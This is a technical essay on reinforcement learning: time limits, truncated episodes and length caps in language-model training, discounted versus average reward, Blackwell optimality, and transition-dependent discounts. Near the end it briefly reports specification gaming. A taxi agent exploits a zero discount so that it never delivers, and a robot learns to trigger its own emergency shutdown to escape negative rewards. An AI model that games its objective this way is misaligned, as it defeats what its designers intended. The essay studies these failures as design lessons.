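V = 1 + γ(1 − 1/T)V

The limit acts like an extra chance of ending, 1/T at each step. V is about 91 when T is 1,000 and about 34 when T is 50. As Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) point out in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, this apparent chance depends on the agent's policy, so it is not a property of the environment. For example, an agent that always moves away from the starting state never experiences a time-out there. A transition-dependent discount cannot describe the limit unless the state includes the clock, because the same transition has discount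 0.99 early in the episode and 0 if it comes last.

The time limit can also change which policy ranks first. In the corridor at γ = 0.99, the walk to the far prize was worth 1.81 and the coin 1. The walk takes eleven actions. If training stops the robot after ten and counts this as a termination, the walk is worth 0 and the coin ranks higher at every γ. Bootstrapping restores the 1.81, but only if the robot has a good estimate for the state where the limit stopped it. A robot that always starts at the beginning of the corridor never reaches the far prize, so it has nothing to base that estimate on. Pardo and colleagues therefore recommend starting episodes from varied states.

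### One gridworld, three policies

Pardo and colleagues demonstrated the difference in a small gridworld with two goals in opposite corners, which give rewards of 50 and 20. Each move gives a reward of −1, and staying put gives 0. An episode starts in a random cell and ends at a goal or after three steps. They trained three agents at γ = 0.99 with Q-learning, a temporal-difference method that estimates the value of each action in each state.

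The first agent treated the time limit as a termination and did not observe the remaining time. It learned to head for the nearest goal, even from cells more than three steps from any goal. The second also treated the limit as a termination but observed the remaining time. It went to the nearest goal when it had enough time and otherwise stayed put, which is optimal for a three-step task. The third did not observe the remaining time but bootstrapped at the limit, a method that Pardo and colleagues call partial-episode bootstrapping. It always headed for the goal worth 50, which is optimal when time is unlimited, although no training episode lasted more than three steps.

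The first agent's policy is wrong for both tasks. During training, a move that doesn't reach a goal uses up the last step a third of the time, so the value of a cell not next to a goal is

V(s) = −1 + ⅔ × 0.99 × V(s') = −1 + 0.66V(s')

where s' is the best neighbouring cell. The agent behaves as if the discount were 0.66. In a cell two steps from the smaller goal and five from the larger, the smaller would be worth 11.5 and the larger 6.9. With the intended discount of 0.99, they would be worth 17.8 and 43.1.

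### When the clock is part of the task

Some time limits are part of the task. A football match ends after ninety minutes, and a team that is behind should take more risks near the end. The target at the last step should then be r alone. The agent also needs to observe the remaining time, because the best action depends on it. If the limit never varies, the elapsed time is enough.

Pardo and colleagues give a minimal example. An agent in state A can stay there and receive a reward of 0, or jump to state B and receive a reward of 1. In B it receives −1 at every later step until the time limit. The best policy is to stay in A until the last step and then jump. An agent that can't observe the time must act the same way at every step in A, so if the limit is longer than one step, its best option is never to jump.

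The effect also appeared in simulated robots. Pardo and colleagues trained agents with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) on 19 control tasks, nearly all with a limit of 1,000 steps. Adding the remaining time to the agent's input significantly improved performance. At γ = 0.99, agents without this input often kept pace at first and then levelled off, partly because agents reach the limit more often as they learn to fall less. At γ = 1, where the missing continuation value is largest, training without this input often diverged.

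With a limit of 300 steps, the agent that could observe the time remaining learned to make Hopper, the one-legged robot, throw itself forward just before time ran out. This gains some distance, and the episode ends before the fall that would follow can reduce the reward. The behaviour is right if the task is to get as far as possible in 300 steps, but useless for a robot that should keep hopping.

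### Training on short episodes for a task without end

For tasks meant to continue, Pardo and colleagues compared ordinary PPO with a version that bootstraps at the time limit. They trained agents on Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d in episodes of 300 steps and tested them for up to a million steps. The bootstrapping agents did significantly better, and ordinary PPO still did worse when its training episodes were lengthened to 1,000 steps. With training episodes of only 200 steps, the bootstrapping agent learned to keep Hopper going for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time.

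Another task had no natural ending. The agent controlled a ball and earned a reward of 1 for pushing a cube to a target, which then moved elsewhere. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target, and test episodes lasted 1,000. An agent that treats step 50 as the end has no incentive to score with the ball and cube well placed for the next target. The bootstrapping agent included the estimated value of rewards after step 50, and it reached far more targets in the test than the agent that treated step 50 as the end.

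Bootstrapping also helped with experience replay, in which an agent stores past transitions and learns from them again. As the agent improves, it times out in different places, so old transitions marked as endings become misleading. Earlier work had found that large stores hurt learning in a gridworld with a 200-step limit. Pardo and colleagues reproduced this result, then found that bootstrapping at the limit made the size of the store almost irrelevant.

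Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, tested the same change with a different algorithm, TD3, and a different physics simulator. Over ten runs per task, bootstrapping at the 1,000-step limit improved performance significantly, especially on Ant and HalfCheetah, which reach the limit more easily. By the calculation above, a limit of 1,000 steps lowers a value of 100 only to about 91, so contradictory targets may explain more of the improvement than the shortened horizon. Reda and colleagues note that researchers often overlook this choice or leave it undocumented.

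### Terminated and truncated

Software made the mistake easy. OpenAI's Gym, a common interface between learning algorithms and simulated tasks, returned a single signal called "done" at the end of every episode, whatever the cause. Its successor, which *Gymnasium* (2024) describes, returns two signals, "terminated" and "truncated". The Farama Foundation's *Gym Migration Guide*, from the organisation that maintains Gymnasium, sets out the change to the learning target:

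old: r + (1 − done) × γV(s')

new: r + (1 − terminated) × γV(s')

Each signal is 1 when it applies and 0 otherwise, so a time-out no longer removes the continuation value. The old interface recorded time-outs, but in a dictionary of extra information that was easy to ignore.

Even with the new signals, the designer still has to decide which time limits belong to the task. According to the Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, a limit inherent to the environment counts as a termination, and the agent must then be able to observe the remaining time. A programmer can also merge the two signals back into "done". This is harmless for deciding when to restart the environment, but using the merged signal to compute the target brings back the old error.

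### Answers that hit the length limit

The same problem arises when developers train language models to reason. Each action is the choice of the next token, a word or part of a word, and an episode is one answer. Usually the only reward comes when a program called a verifier checks the final result. Developers cap the number of tokens to save computing time. If the cap cuts off an answer before its result, the verifier has nothing to check, and by default the answer is scored as a failure. *PAEC* (2026) used a cap of 3,072 tokens, which cut off about a tenth of answers early in training. It notes that scoring these answers as failures may select against long answers even when their reasoning is useful.

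*DAPO* (2025), an openly released training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, argues that penalising sound but unfinished reasoning adds noise to the reward. It therefore excludes unfinished answers from the update, a method called overlong filtering. On problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, this raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score from 30% to 36%. The developers later added a penalty that grows from 0 to 1 over the last 4,096 tokens before a cap of 20,480, and the score rose from 38% to 41%. They added the techniques one after another, so these gains might differ in another order.

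Later results are mixed and depend on the cap. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) compared training with and without filtering as the cap rose. At 8,000 tokens, where the cap initially cut off about 30% of answers, filtering clearly helped. The benefit shrank at 16,000 and had nearly vanished at 24,000. At 32,000, the model trained without filtering did better, with 63.5% against 62.3% on AIME 2025 and 48.0% against 45.1% on a coding benchmark. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of training techniques, also found that filtering helped less at 20,000 tokens than at 8,000. At the higher cap, many unfinished answers were repetitive or would never have stopped, so there was less good reasoning for filtering to preserve.

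The last cap in the AceReason training was also a real limit of the tested task, because the standard test allowed 32,000 tokens, while the earlier caps only saved computation. This can't fully explain why the model trained without filtering did better, because it kept its lead in coding when the test allowed 64,000 tokens.

In the experiments of *VL Norm* (2025), filtering produced the longest answers of the methods compared, probably because the model isn't penalized for reaching the cap. Filtering can also discard too much data. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which many good answers were long, so filtering discarded most of each batch and learning stalled. Raising the cap fixed the problem. *Rufus-Air* (2026) also raised its cap, from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, which reduced the share of answers reaching it from 11–28% to less than 0.1%.

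### Ranking models by the answers they finish

Ignoring unfinished answers can reverse a ranking of models. Suppose one model finishes 90% of its answers and gets 60% of those right, while another finishes 10% and gets 80% of those right. The first solves 54% of all questions and the second 8%, but the second ranks higher if only finished answers count.

*EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) shows how training can end up with this objective. PPO trains an actor, which writes the answers, and a critic, which predicts their reward. An answer becomes more likely if its reward exceeds the prediction and less likely if it falls short. Suppose half the answers finish, with an average reward of 0.6, and the others get 0. A critic trained only on finished answers predicts 0.6, so finished answers match the prediction on average and the actor's updates have no net tendency to make finishing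 more likely. A critic trained on all the answers predicts 0.3. Finished answers then exceed the prediction by 0.3 on average, which makes finishing more likely even if the actor still learns only from finished answers.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on coding problems with a 9-billion-parameter model and a cap of 32,768 tokens. When they filtered the data for both actor and critic, the reward for finished answers rose while the share of unfinished answers approached 100%. Without filtering, the reward collapsed repeatedly. Filtering for the actor alone worked best, but two of three such runs in a later comparison still collapsed. The critic needed further changes before training was stable.

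### Estimating how an unfinished answer would have ended

Language-model training can also bootstrap. *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) generates answers in windows of 8,000 tokens, up to a total of 24,000, and updates the actor after each window without waiting for the answers to finish. It assumes that one more token hardly changes an answer's prospects, so the value just after the cut equals the value just before it. With no discount and no reward yet, the error in the critic's prediction at the cut is

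0 + V(s') − V(s) = 0

and the interruption counts neither for nor against the answer. Treating it as a failed ending would make the error −V(s), which penalises the most promising answers most. The method scored 62% on AIME 2024 and took 60% less time than the PPO training whose performance it matched. The critic learns only from answers that have finished, so its own estimates never become its training data.

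Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, go further and replace the verifier during this stage of training with a critic trained earlier on verified answers. The critic estimates the chance of success at the last token, even if the answer is unfinished, and the reward is 1 if the estimate passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. With a cap of 4,096 tokens, about half the answers in each batch were unfinished. The model averaged 47.6% on two mathematics tests that allowed 12,288 tokens, compared with 46.6% for ordinary PPO under the same training cap, and used 19% less computing time. A one-point difference between single runs is weak evidence of an advantage. The critic also scored the finished answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how unfinished answers were treated.

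When answers were capped at 1,024 tokens, only 0.7% finished, and the critic had too little reasoning to judge. Only 21% of the answers it marked as successes were correct. The training solve rate rose from 5.5% to 19.3%, while the score on the longer tests fell from 49.1% to 39.1%.

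## Two endless loops: discounted reward against average reward

A continuing task has no last step, so undiscounted rewards can add up to infinity for good and bad policies alike. Designers usually either discount the rewards or compare policies by average reward, the long-run reward per step. These two methods can rank policies in opposite orders.

Suppose a robot stands at a junction between two loops. Loop A takes 5 steps and gives a reward of 5 on the last one. Loop B takes 10 steps and gives a reward of 20 on the last one. Both lead back to the junction, where the robot chooses again, forever. Always taking A gives an average reward of 1 per step, and always taking B gives 2.

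With a discount, A's first payment has weight γ⁴, because it comes on the fifth step, and each later payment has γ⁵ times the weight of the one before. B's first payment has weight γ⁹. The values from the junction are

V_A = 5γ⁴/(1−γ⁵)

V_B = 20γ⁹/(1−γ¹⁰)

Dividing the second by the first gives 4γ⁵/(1+γ⁵). Loop B ranks first when this ratio is above 1, which requires γ⁵ > 1/3, or γ above about 0.803. Below that, A ranks first, although it earns half as much in the long run.

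### Averaging over the states a policy visits

The value of loop B is lowest at the junction, where the next reward is farthest away. At γ = 0.7, always taking B has a value of 0.83 from the junction but 20.6 from the last state before the reward. The robot spends equal time in these two states, so a designer might prefer to average the value over the whole loop.

To do this for any policy, let d(s) be the long-run share of steps that the policy spends in state s. Assume that these shares exist and don't depend on where the robot starts. Let J be the average of the discounted values v(s), with each state weighted by d(s). The value of a state is the expected reward for the next step plus γ times the expected value of the state after it. Averaged over d, the first part is the policy's average reward r̄. The second part is γJ, because a robot whose state follows the distribution d still follows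 it one step later. Therefore

J = r̄ + γJ

J = r̄/(1−γ)

Adding up each reward's weight across the returns gives the same result. A reward has weight 1 in the return that starts at its own step, γ in the return that starts one step earlier, γ² in the one before that, and so on. Every reward therefore has the same total weight, 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ).

| γ | A from the junction | B from the junction | A averaged over its loop | B averaged over its loop |
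|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1.44 | 0.83 | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| 0.80 | 3.05 | 3.01 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.90 | 8.01 | 11.90 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 98.0 | 191.1 | 100 | 200 |

In the last two columns, B is always worth twice as much as A. No choice of γ can change that ranking, not even γ = 0, where only the next reward counts. The same argument works for any discounting scheme whose weights depend only on the delay and have a finite sum. It fails for the hyperbolic weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, because their sum is infinite.

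### The case against a discount in continuing tasks

In *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) use this identity to argue that the discount has no place in the definition of a continuing task, such as routing internet packets or controlling the temperature of a data centre. If the discount can't affect the ranking, it is a setting of the learning algorithm and not part of the goal. They credit the identity to Singh and colleagues (1994) and to Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (2018).

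They reject the obvious alternative of ranking policies by their value from the start state. An agent in a continuing task may never return to its start state and may spend most of its time far from it, so start-state value gives too much weight to the beginning of an endless task. A designer could choose some other fixed weighting of states, but would then have to give the agent that weighting as extra information, like a second reward function.

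Their title refers to a different problem. An optimal discounted policy is usually defined as one that has the highest value in every state. Such a policy always exists when a policy can specify a separate action for each state, as in a table. Large problems need function approximation, in which a model with limited capacity, such as a neural network, has to generalise across states. The agent can then represent only some policies, and there may not be one among them that matches or beats the others in every state.

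For example, suppose a robot passes through two doors in turn, forever, and its camera can't tell them apart, so it has to follow the same rule at both. Going left earns a reward of 3 at the first door and 0 at the second, while going right earns 0 at the first and 4 at the second. At γ = 0.5, always going left is worth 4 from the first door and 2 from the second, while always going right is worth 2.67 and 5.33. No rule is best from both doors, even if the robot can choose at random, because going left more often raises the value at the first door and lowers it at the second. The average reward per step is 1.5 for always going left and 2 for always going right, so always going right ranks first on that measure.

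Start-state value would also rank the policies, because it assigns each one a single number, however limited the set of policies. The claim in the title therefore holds when policies are compared state by state, but not for every use of a discount. Naik and colleagues' only objection to start-state value is that it measures the wrong thing.

Despite the identity, γ can still affect which loop an algorithm chooses in practice. Q-learning and similar algorithms choose the action with the highest discounted value in the current state. At the junction with γ = 0.7, such an algorithm takes loop A because it compares values from the junction and doesn't account for the extra time the robot would spend in valuable states if it chose B. Naik and colleagues make the same point with a choice between an immediate reward of 1 and a reward of 2 after five steps. They write that for these algorithms the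 discount "actually changes the problem being solved".

### When the discount describes something real

Sometimes the designer does want later rewards to count for less. Dewanto and Gallagher call such discounts inherent. If the rewards are money, γ corresponds to an interest rate of (1−γ)/γ per step, which is about 25% at the threshold of γ = 0.803. An owner who can reinvest each payment at a higher rate should send the robot round loop A, because its payments, though smaller, come sooner.

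A risk of breakdown can also favour loop A. If the robot has a 30% chance of stopping for good after each step, it survives long enough to collect A's first payment with probability 0.24 and B's with probability 0.04, so A is the better choice. Average reward doesn't distinguish the two policies, because the robot eventually stops under either one and receives 0 from then on, which makes both long-run averages 0.

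Naik and colleagues could accept a discount that represents the chance of a breakdown, because a task that may stop at any step isn't a continuing task. Impatience is harder to dismiss, because a company that has to earn back the price of a robot in its first few weeks has good reason to give more weight to those weeks and to the place where the robot starts. Whether the start state deserves special treatment depends on what the designer wants, even though the robot never returns there. Some theorists derive a discount from axioms about rational preferences, without appealing to interest or breakdowns.

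The argument against treating γ as part of the task is strongest when someone picked 0.99 because it is the default in a software library.

### One policy for every discount near 1

Average reward also has a weakness, because it ignores any return gathered in finite time (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023, *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*). A robot that takes loop A a million times and then switches to B for good has the same average reward as one that takes B from the start.

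A policy is Blackwell optimal if it stays optimal for every γ from some threshold up to 1. For any γ above 0.803, the million laps of A reduce the discounted value, so only the robot that takes B from the start is Blackwell optimal. Every Blackwell-optimal policy also has the highest possible average reward, but the converse is false.

An expansion that Dewanto and Gallagher trace to Blackwell (1962) shows how the two criteria fit together. As γ approaches 1, the discounted value of a policy approaches

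r̄/(1−γ) + b

where b, called the bias, measures the advantage or disadvantage of the starting state. From the junction, this gives 1/(1−γ) − 2 for loop A and 2/(1−γ) − 9 for loop B. At γ = 0.99 these are 98 and 191, close to the exact values in the table. B has the larger disadvantage because its payment is further away. When γ is close enough to 1, the first term outweighs any difference in bias, and the bias matters only between policies with equal average rewards.

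A finite environment always has a Blackwell-optimal policy, because the ranking of policies can change only finitely many times as γ rises towards 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik use the term Blackwell discount factor for a value above which every optimal discounted policy is Blackwell optimal. This is useful when running a solver, because any optimal policy it returns for such a γ will be Blackwell optimal. If we knew only that some Blackwell-optimal policy remains optimal, the solver might instead return a tied policy that is not Blackwell optimal.

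### Finding the threshold

Raising γ until the best policy stops changing can fail to find the threshold. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) includes an example with a fork. The left branch gives a reward of 10 immediately. The right branch gives 0, then 50, then −50, for a value of 50γ − 50γ². The right branch is better when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72, and the left branch is better outside that range. A designer who tried 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 would get the right branch every time and might stop there, although the left branch is Blackwell optimal.

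The threshold rises with the distance to the larger reward, so no fixed γ works in every environment. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* proves that for any γ, there is an environment in which the agent keeps collecting a small recurring reward and never pursues a larger, distant one.

Bounds on the threshold exist for environments with known parameters. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) improves them for a class of two-player games that includes ordinary Markov decision processes as the one-player case. The bounds assume whole-number rewards and depend on the number of states n, the largest reward and the common denominator of the transition probabilities. In the worst case, the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) at the threshold grows about as fast as 2^(n/3),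 which is on the order of a million steps for 60 states.

Deterministic environments are easier, and an older result that Allamigeon and colleagues cite guarantees the best average reward in them once the effective horizon exceeds 8Wn³. The two loops have n = 14 states between them and a largest reward of W = 20, so the guarantee requires a horizon of about 439,000 steps, although the loops actually need only about 5. Relying on the bound would greatly increase computing time, which grows in proportion to 1/(1−γ) for standard methods and with its cube for some methods that learn from experience. Naik and colleagues add that most algorithms for learning discounted values become less stable as γ approaches 1.

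Algorithms for average reward avoid the threshold by comparing rewards with the current average, without using a discount. If the robot always takes loop A, it earns 1 per step. One lap of B yields 20 over 10 steps, which is 10 more than the robot would normally earn in that time, so B is worth trying. Once the robot earns 2 per step, a lap of A yields 5 where it would normally earn 10, so it has no reason to go back. But Grand-Clément and Petrik note that nearly all recent algorithms of this kind rely on assumptions about the environment, for instance that every policy eventually settles into a single set of recurring states. Checking this assumption is computationally intractable in general, even with a complete description of the environment.

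### A smaller discount as a learning aid

So far the agent has known the value of each policy exactly. When it has to learn values from experience, a smaller γ can lead to a better policy even if the designer doesn't want to discount. Temporal-difference learning builds each estimate on the estimate for the next state, so errors pass from one state to another, multiplied by γ each time. If every update is off by as much as ε, the final value can be off by ε/(1−γ), which is 10ε at γ = 0.9 and 100ε at γ = 0.99. Lowering γ reduces this accumulated error but also gives distant rewards less weight.

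At the junction, a designer who cares about average reward can safely train with γ = 0.9, because B still ranks first. At γ = 0.7, training would produce the wrong policy, however accurate the estimates were.

Samiei and colleagues measured which discounts work best in three grid-world tasks, judging agents by undiscounted total reward. In the foraging task, the agent had up to 5,000 steps to collect 40 items worth 1 each. Of the ten discounts tested, the best was γ = 0.938 (an effective horizon of 16 steps) when the items were tightly clustered and γ = 0.969 (32 steps) when they were more spread out. Both did better than γ = 1, even though γ = 1 matched the measure of success. The best γ also tended to be larger when there were fewer items.

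The other tasks needed longer horizons. In one, the agent had to reach a goal worth 40 while avoiding lava cells, and horizons from 32 to 512 steps worked well. In the other, the agent had to collect a jackpot worth 36 before it disappeared, along with eight small rewards worth 4 in total, and a horizon of 128 steps worked best. Accumulated error may not fully explain these results, because the agent's state included only its position and orientation, not which items it had already collected. A long horizon could therefore lead the agent to expect reward from items that were gone.

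Samiei and colleagues avoided choosing one discount by hand by training ten sets of value estimates, each with a different discount, and a small network that weighted them according to the current state. The target for the combined estimate had γ = 1, so the objective remained undiscounted and the ten discounts served as learning aids. The agent faced the three tasks in sequence, with 4,000 episodes of each. Its return stayed between 36 and 40 in all ten runs, close to the return from the best single discount for each task.

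However, the network often chose discounts poorly. In the jackpot task, five runs gave most weight to discounts that had performed worse when used alone. The agent still collected the jackpot in every run, but it was less reliable at finding the small rewards. The experimenters also helped the agent by resetting its exploration and learning rate at every change of task and by tuning the learning rate for each task beforehand.

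### Learning a discount for each state

*AdaGamma* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) also treats γ as a learning aid when the goal is an undiscounted or long-term return. A γ below 1 then adds some bias to the estimates but reduces their variance. The best balance may differ from state to state, so the method trains a small network to choose a discount γ(s) between 0.9 and 0.999 for each state.

The target for a state's value is r + γ(s)V(s'). Training this network to reduce the gap between the target and the current estimate fails, because shrinking γ(s) can reduce the gap by making the target depend less on uncertain later values. In one test, this produced nearly the same discount everywhere, about 0.911, with a standard deviation of 0.0014 across states. AdaGamma instead adjusts γ(s) so that the one-step target matches a five-step return calculated with a separate reference discount, so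 the network can no longer reduce its error just by shortening the horizon. In the same test, the average discount was 0.971 and the standard deviation was about 15 times larger.

The researchers added the method to PPO and to SAC, another standard algorithm, and compared each with the same algorithm using a fixed γ of 0.99, over five runs. The table gives average rewards.

| Task | SAC, fixed | SAC, AdaGamma | PPO, fixed | PPO, AdaGamma |
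|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyPointGoal1 | 27.8 | 28.3 | 22.6 | 26.3 |
| Humanoid | 5,371 | 6,908 | 412 | 477 |
| Ant | 3,101 | 4,130 | 990 | 1,172 |

The gain for SAC on Humanoid is large compared with the variation between runs. The evidence on Ant is weaker, because AdaGamma's scores had a standard deviation of 1,155. A fixed discount equal to AdaGamma's average discount did worse than AdaGamma on all three tasks, which suggests that varying the discount between states helped.

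Wang and colleagues also tested the method on the delivery platform JD Logistics, where it chose which coupons to offer. They divided about a million users between AdaGamma and standard SAC for four weeks. AdaGamma produced a larger increase in orders per user throughout, while the two groups' overall coupon discounts differed by less than 0.1%. The company wanted more orders for its spending on coupons, which didn't require a different γ for each customer's situation, so γ was again a learning aid.

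A learning aid of this kind can still change which policy the agent prefers. Any constant discount between 0.9 and 0.999 ranks loop B above loop A. But if γ(s) is 0.999 in the four states that belong only to loop A and 0.9 everywhere else, A has a value of about 43 from the junction and B about 12, although every discount is well above the threshold of 0.803. The paper proves that, for a fixed γ(s) and exact calculations, its learning procedure converges to the best policy for the objective defined by that γ(s), including SAC's usual bonus for randomness. That policy need not have the highest undiscounted or average reward, so the evidence for AdaGamma as a learning aid comes from the paper's experiments.

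## Episodic and continuing tasks in one formalism: the chain and the taxi

AdaGamma varies the discount from state to state to help an algorithm learn, whereas White proposed a varying discount to define the task itself.

In the usual formalism, the ending of an episode is a state of the environment, so a designer who wants a different ending has to change the environment. White separates the two. The environment consists only of states, actions and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. A task is a separate list of four things:

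- a set of policies to evaluate or choose from
- a reward r(s,a,s')
- a discount γ(s,a,s') between 0 and 1
- an interest function i(s), a weight of 0 or more that sets how much each state matters

For example, one agent in an office may have to reach the kitchen and another the conference room. They share an environment but have different tasks. If the designer cares only about behaviour in part of the building, the interest is 1 there and 0 elsewhere.

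Murphy still treats episodic and continuing tasks separately, using an absorbing state for episodic tasks and average reward for continuing ones. White argues that this division has led to separate convergence proofs and separate versions of the same algorithm. If we represent termination as a discount of 0, the algorithm receives a discount with each reward, and the same code handles both kinds of task.

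With a constant γ, ranking policies by their value averaged over the states they visit gives the same order as ranking them by average reward. White notes that this no longer holds when the discount depends on the transition. Of the two loops, A gives a reward of 5 every five steps and B gives 20 every ten. Suppose every discount is 1, except for a 0 on the last step of A and a 0 on each of the last two steps of B. All five states of A then have value 5. In B, the last state has value 20 and the other nine have value 0, for an average of 2. A therefore ranks first, although B gives twice as much reward per step.

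### The chain

White's first example has three states in a row, s₁, s₂ and s₃. The agent starts in s₁ and can go left or right. Every step gives a reward of −1. Going right from s₃ completes the task and puts the agent back in s₁. Suppose that going left from s₁ leaves the agent in s₁.

With an absorbing state, the agent would go right from s₃ and stay in the extra state forever. In practice a program then has to move it back to s₁, by a jump that the model of the environment doesn't contain. White instead keeps the three states, makes the return to s₁ an ordinary transition, and sets

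γ(s₃, right, s₁) = 0

with a discount of 1 on every other transition. Always going right has a return of −3 from s₁, −2 from s₂ and −1 from s₃, exactly as in the episodic version. In temporal-difference learning, the target for the last step is −1 + 0 × V(s₁) = −1, so nothing from the next attempt leaks into the estimate for this one.

The same discount of 0 also clears the eligibility trace, a record of recently visited states that some algorithms use to assign credit for a reward. Because the algorithm multiplies the trace by the discount at each step, it doesn't need the separate end-of-episode reset that episodic code requires and that programmers sometimes get wrong.

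White also notes that researchers usually cap the length of an episode in experiments, and that a low cap can penalise an algorithm that is slow in its first few episodes but learns quickly afterwards. If the experience is one continuous stream, researchers can limit the total number of steps instead.

### Why a discount on a state fails

State-dependent discounts are older than transition-dependent ones, and White traces them to work by Richard Sutton from 1995. In the usual version, the discount γ(s') depends on the state s' that the agent enters. The transition that should end the episode goes from s₃ to s₁, so either state could be given a discount of 0, but both choices produce wrong values.

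Under White's test policy, the agent goes right with probability 0.75 in every state. The table gives the expected return for taking each action in s₂ and s₃ and following this policy afterwards.

| Action | γ(s₃, right, s₁) = 0 | γ(s₁) = 0 | γ(s₃) = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left from s₂ | −6.04 | −1 | −4.11 |
| Right from s₂ | −2.93 | −2.54 | −1 |
| Left from s₃ | −4.70 | −3.15 | −2.78 |
| Right from s₃ | −1 | −1 | −4.11 |

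The first column is correct, and going right is better in both states. Setting γ(s₁) = 0 gives the correct value for finishing, but it also excludes later rewards when the agent moves back from s₂ to s₁, so going left from s₂ looks better than going right. Setting γ(s₃) = 0 excludes later rewards one step too early, so completing the task from s₃ looks worse than turning back.

These errors change the best policy. With γ(s₁) = 0, the agent does best by going left in s₁ forever, because the first move gives a reward of −1 and re-enters s₁, where the zero discount removes all later rewards from the return. The start state has a value of −1 under this policy, compared with −3 for always going right. With γ(s₃) = 0, an agent that picks the best action in each state moves back and forth between s₂ and s₃ and never finishes.

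Attaching the discount to the state the agent leaves, as AdaGamma (Wang et al.) does, doesn't solve the problem either. A discount of 0 at s₃ gives going right its correct value of −1, but it also gives going left a value of −1, so the agent has no reason to prefer finishing.

The remedy is to add a state s₄ with γ(s₄) = 0. Going right from s₃ now leads to s₄, and from there the agent moves on to s₁. All the values are then correct, because the agent passes through s₄ only when it completes the task. But the agent now spends some of its time in a state that has no counterpart in the environment. If the algorithm estimates values from features of each state, the designer has to give s₄ the same features as s₁, or none at all. Otherwise the algorithm uses some of its limited capacity to learn the value of s₄, which nobody needs.

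A discount that depends on the state and action would also work in this chain, because going right from s₃ always leads to s₁. If the move sometimes failed and left the agent in s₃, going right would not always complete the task, so the discount would have to depend on the next state too.

### The taxi

White's second example is a version of the taxi domain, a standard test problem. A taxi moves around a five-by-five grid with walls and four platforms. It has to pick up a passenger at one platform and drop them off at another. Every step gives a reward of −1, except for a successful pickup or drop-off, which gives 0.

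White adds a penalty of 0.05 for turning right, 0.1 for turning left and 0.2 for reversing, and doubles these penalties when the passenger is on board. The direction in which the taxi arrives at the pickup therefore affects the return from the rest of the trip.

The pickup is a natural subgoal, and White compares two ways of marking it with a discount. Hard termination sets the discount on the pickup transition to 0, so rewards after the pickup don't count. Soft termination sets it to a small positive number, here 0.1, so later rewards still count a little. All other discounts are 0.99. Other designers use similar partial terminations to enforce constraints.

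In White's illustrated example, the taxi starts two columns to the left of the passenger and one row below, facing right. Both versions take three moves to reach the passenger and five to reach the destination. The soft version moves right, up and right, and picks up the passenger facing right. The hard version moves right twice and then up, which takes one fewer turn before the pickup but leaves the taxi facing the wrong way for the second leg. White reports a total reward of −7.7 for the soft version and −8 for the hard one.

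The difference comes from the penalties for turning. The soft version's route incurs 0.15 in penalties before the pickup and 0.20 after it, while the hard version's incurs 0.10 and 0.40. Hard termination excludes the second leg from the return the taxi maximizes on the first, so the taxi chooses a route that reduces the penalty by 0.05 before the pickup but increases it by 0.20 afterwards.

However, these costs don't reproduce all of White's results. Eight moves at −1 plus the turns give −8.35 and −8.50, but White reports −7.7 and −8. With the same costs, the soft version's route ranks higher only if the discount at the pickup is above about 0.26, so 0.1 would be too low. The experiment may have used different costs from those White describes. The mechanism is sound, but the discount at a soft termination has to be high enough to change which route ranks higher, and that threshold depends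 on costs the designer may not have worked out.

### The taxi that never delivers

A third version uses a state-dependent discount, which is 0 whenever the taxi enters a state in which it is at the pickup platform with the passenger on board. The taxi collects the passenger, then keeps driving to the next cell and back without ever making a delivery.

No reward in this task is positive, so the taxi can benefit from a transition that removes all later rewards from its return. It can make one by driving back to the platform with its passenger. White gives the penalty for going back as 2.6, which is smaller than the penalty for driving to the destination. The taxi faces the same choice each time it leaves the platform.

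The designer meant the discount of 0 to mark a completed pickup, but it also gives the taxi a way to keep later negative rewards out of its return. Kobayashi's robot had the same incentive when it learned to trigger its own emergency shutdown. The shutdown ended the robot's episode, whereas the taxi still receives a negative reward for every step and turn after the point where the return is cut off.

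The transition-dependent versions contain a similar incentive, but here it helps the designer. A pickup requires a waiting passenger, so a taxi with someone on board must deliver them before it can reach the next low discount. With hard termination, the taxi delivers partly to cut off later negative rewards.

White also ran each policy 5,000 times, for 100 steps each time. The table, from the conference version of White's paper, shows the average number of successful pickups and drop-offs and the average extra penalty for turning.

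| Discount | Pickups and drop-offs | Cost of turns |
|---|---|---|
| Soft termination | 7.74 | 5.54 |
| Hard termination | 7.73 | 5.83 |
| State-dependent | 0.00 | 18.8 |
| Constant, 0.1 | 0.00 | 2.48 |
| Constant, 0.5 | 0.04 | 2.51 |
| Constant, 0.7 | 7.12 | 4.52 |
| Constant, 0.8 | 7.34 | 4.62 |
| Constant, 0.9 | 3.52 | 4.57 |
| Constant, 0.99 | 0.01 | 2.45 |

Soft and hard termination complete the same number of trips, and soft termination reduces the turning penalty by only about 5%. A constant discount of 0.8 does about as well as either. If the first column counts complete trips, each trip saves 2 points because the pickup and drop-off incur no penalty, so at γ = 0.8 the taxi loses 0.80 points on trips compared with soft termination but saves 0.92 on turns.

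### Why most constant discounts fail

With most of the constant discounts, the taxi almost never completes a trip. White attributes this to numerical imprecision. In theory, a constant discount should lead to the policy with the best average reward, but nearly every reward is close to −1, and small differences due to orientation are hard to detect in a long discounted sum.

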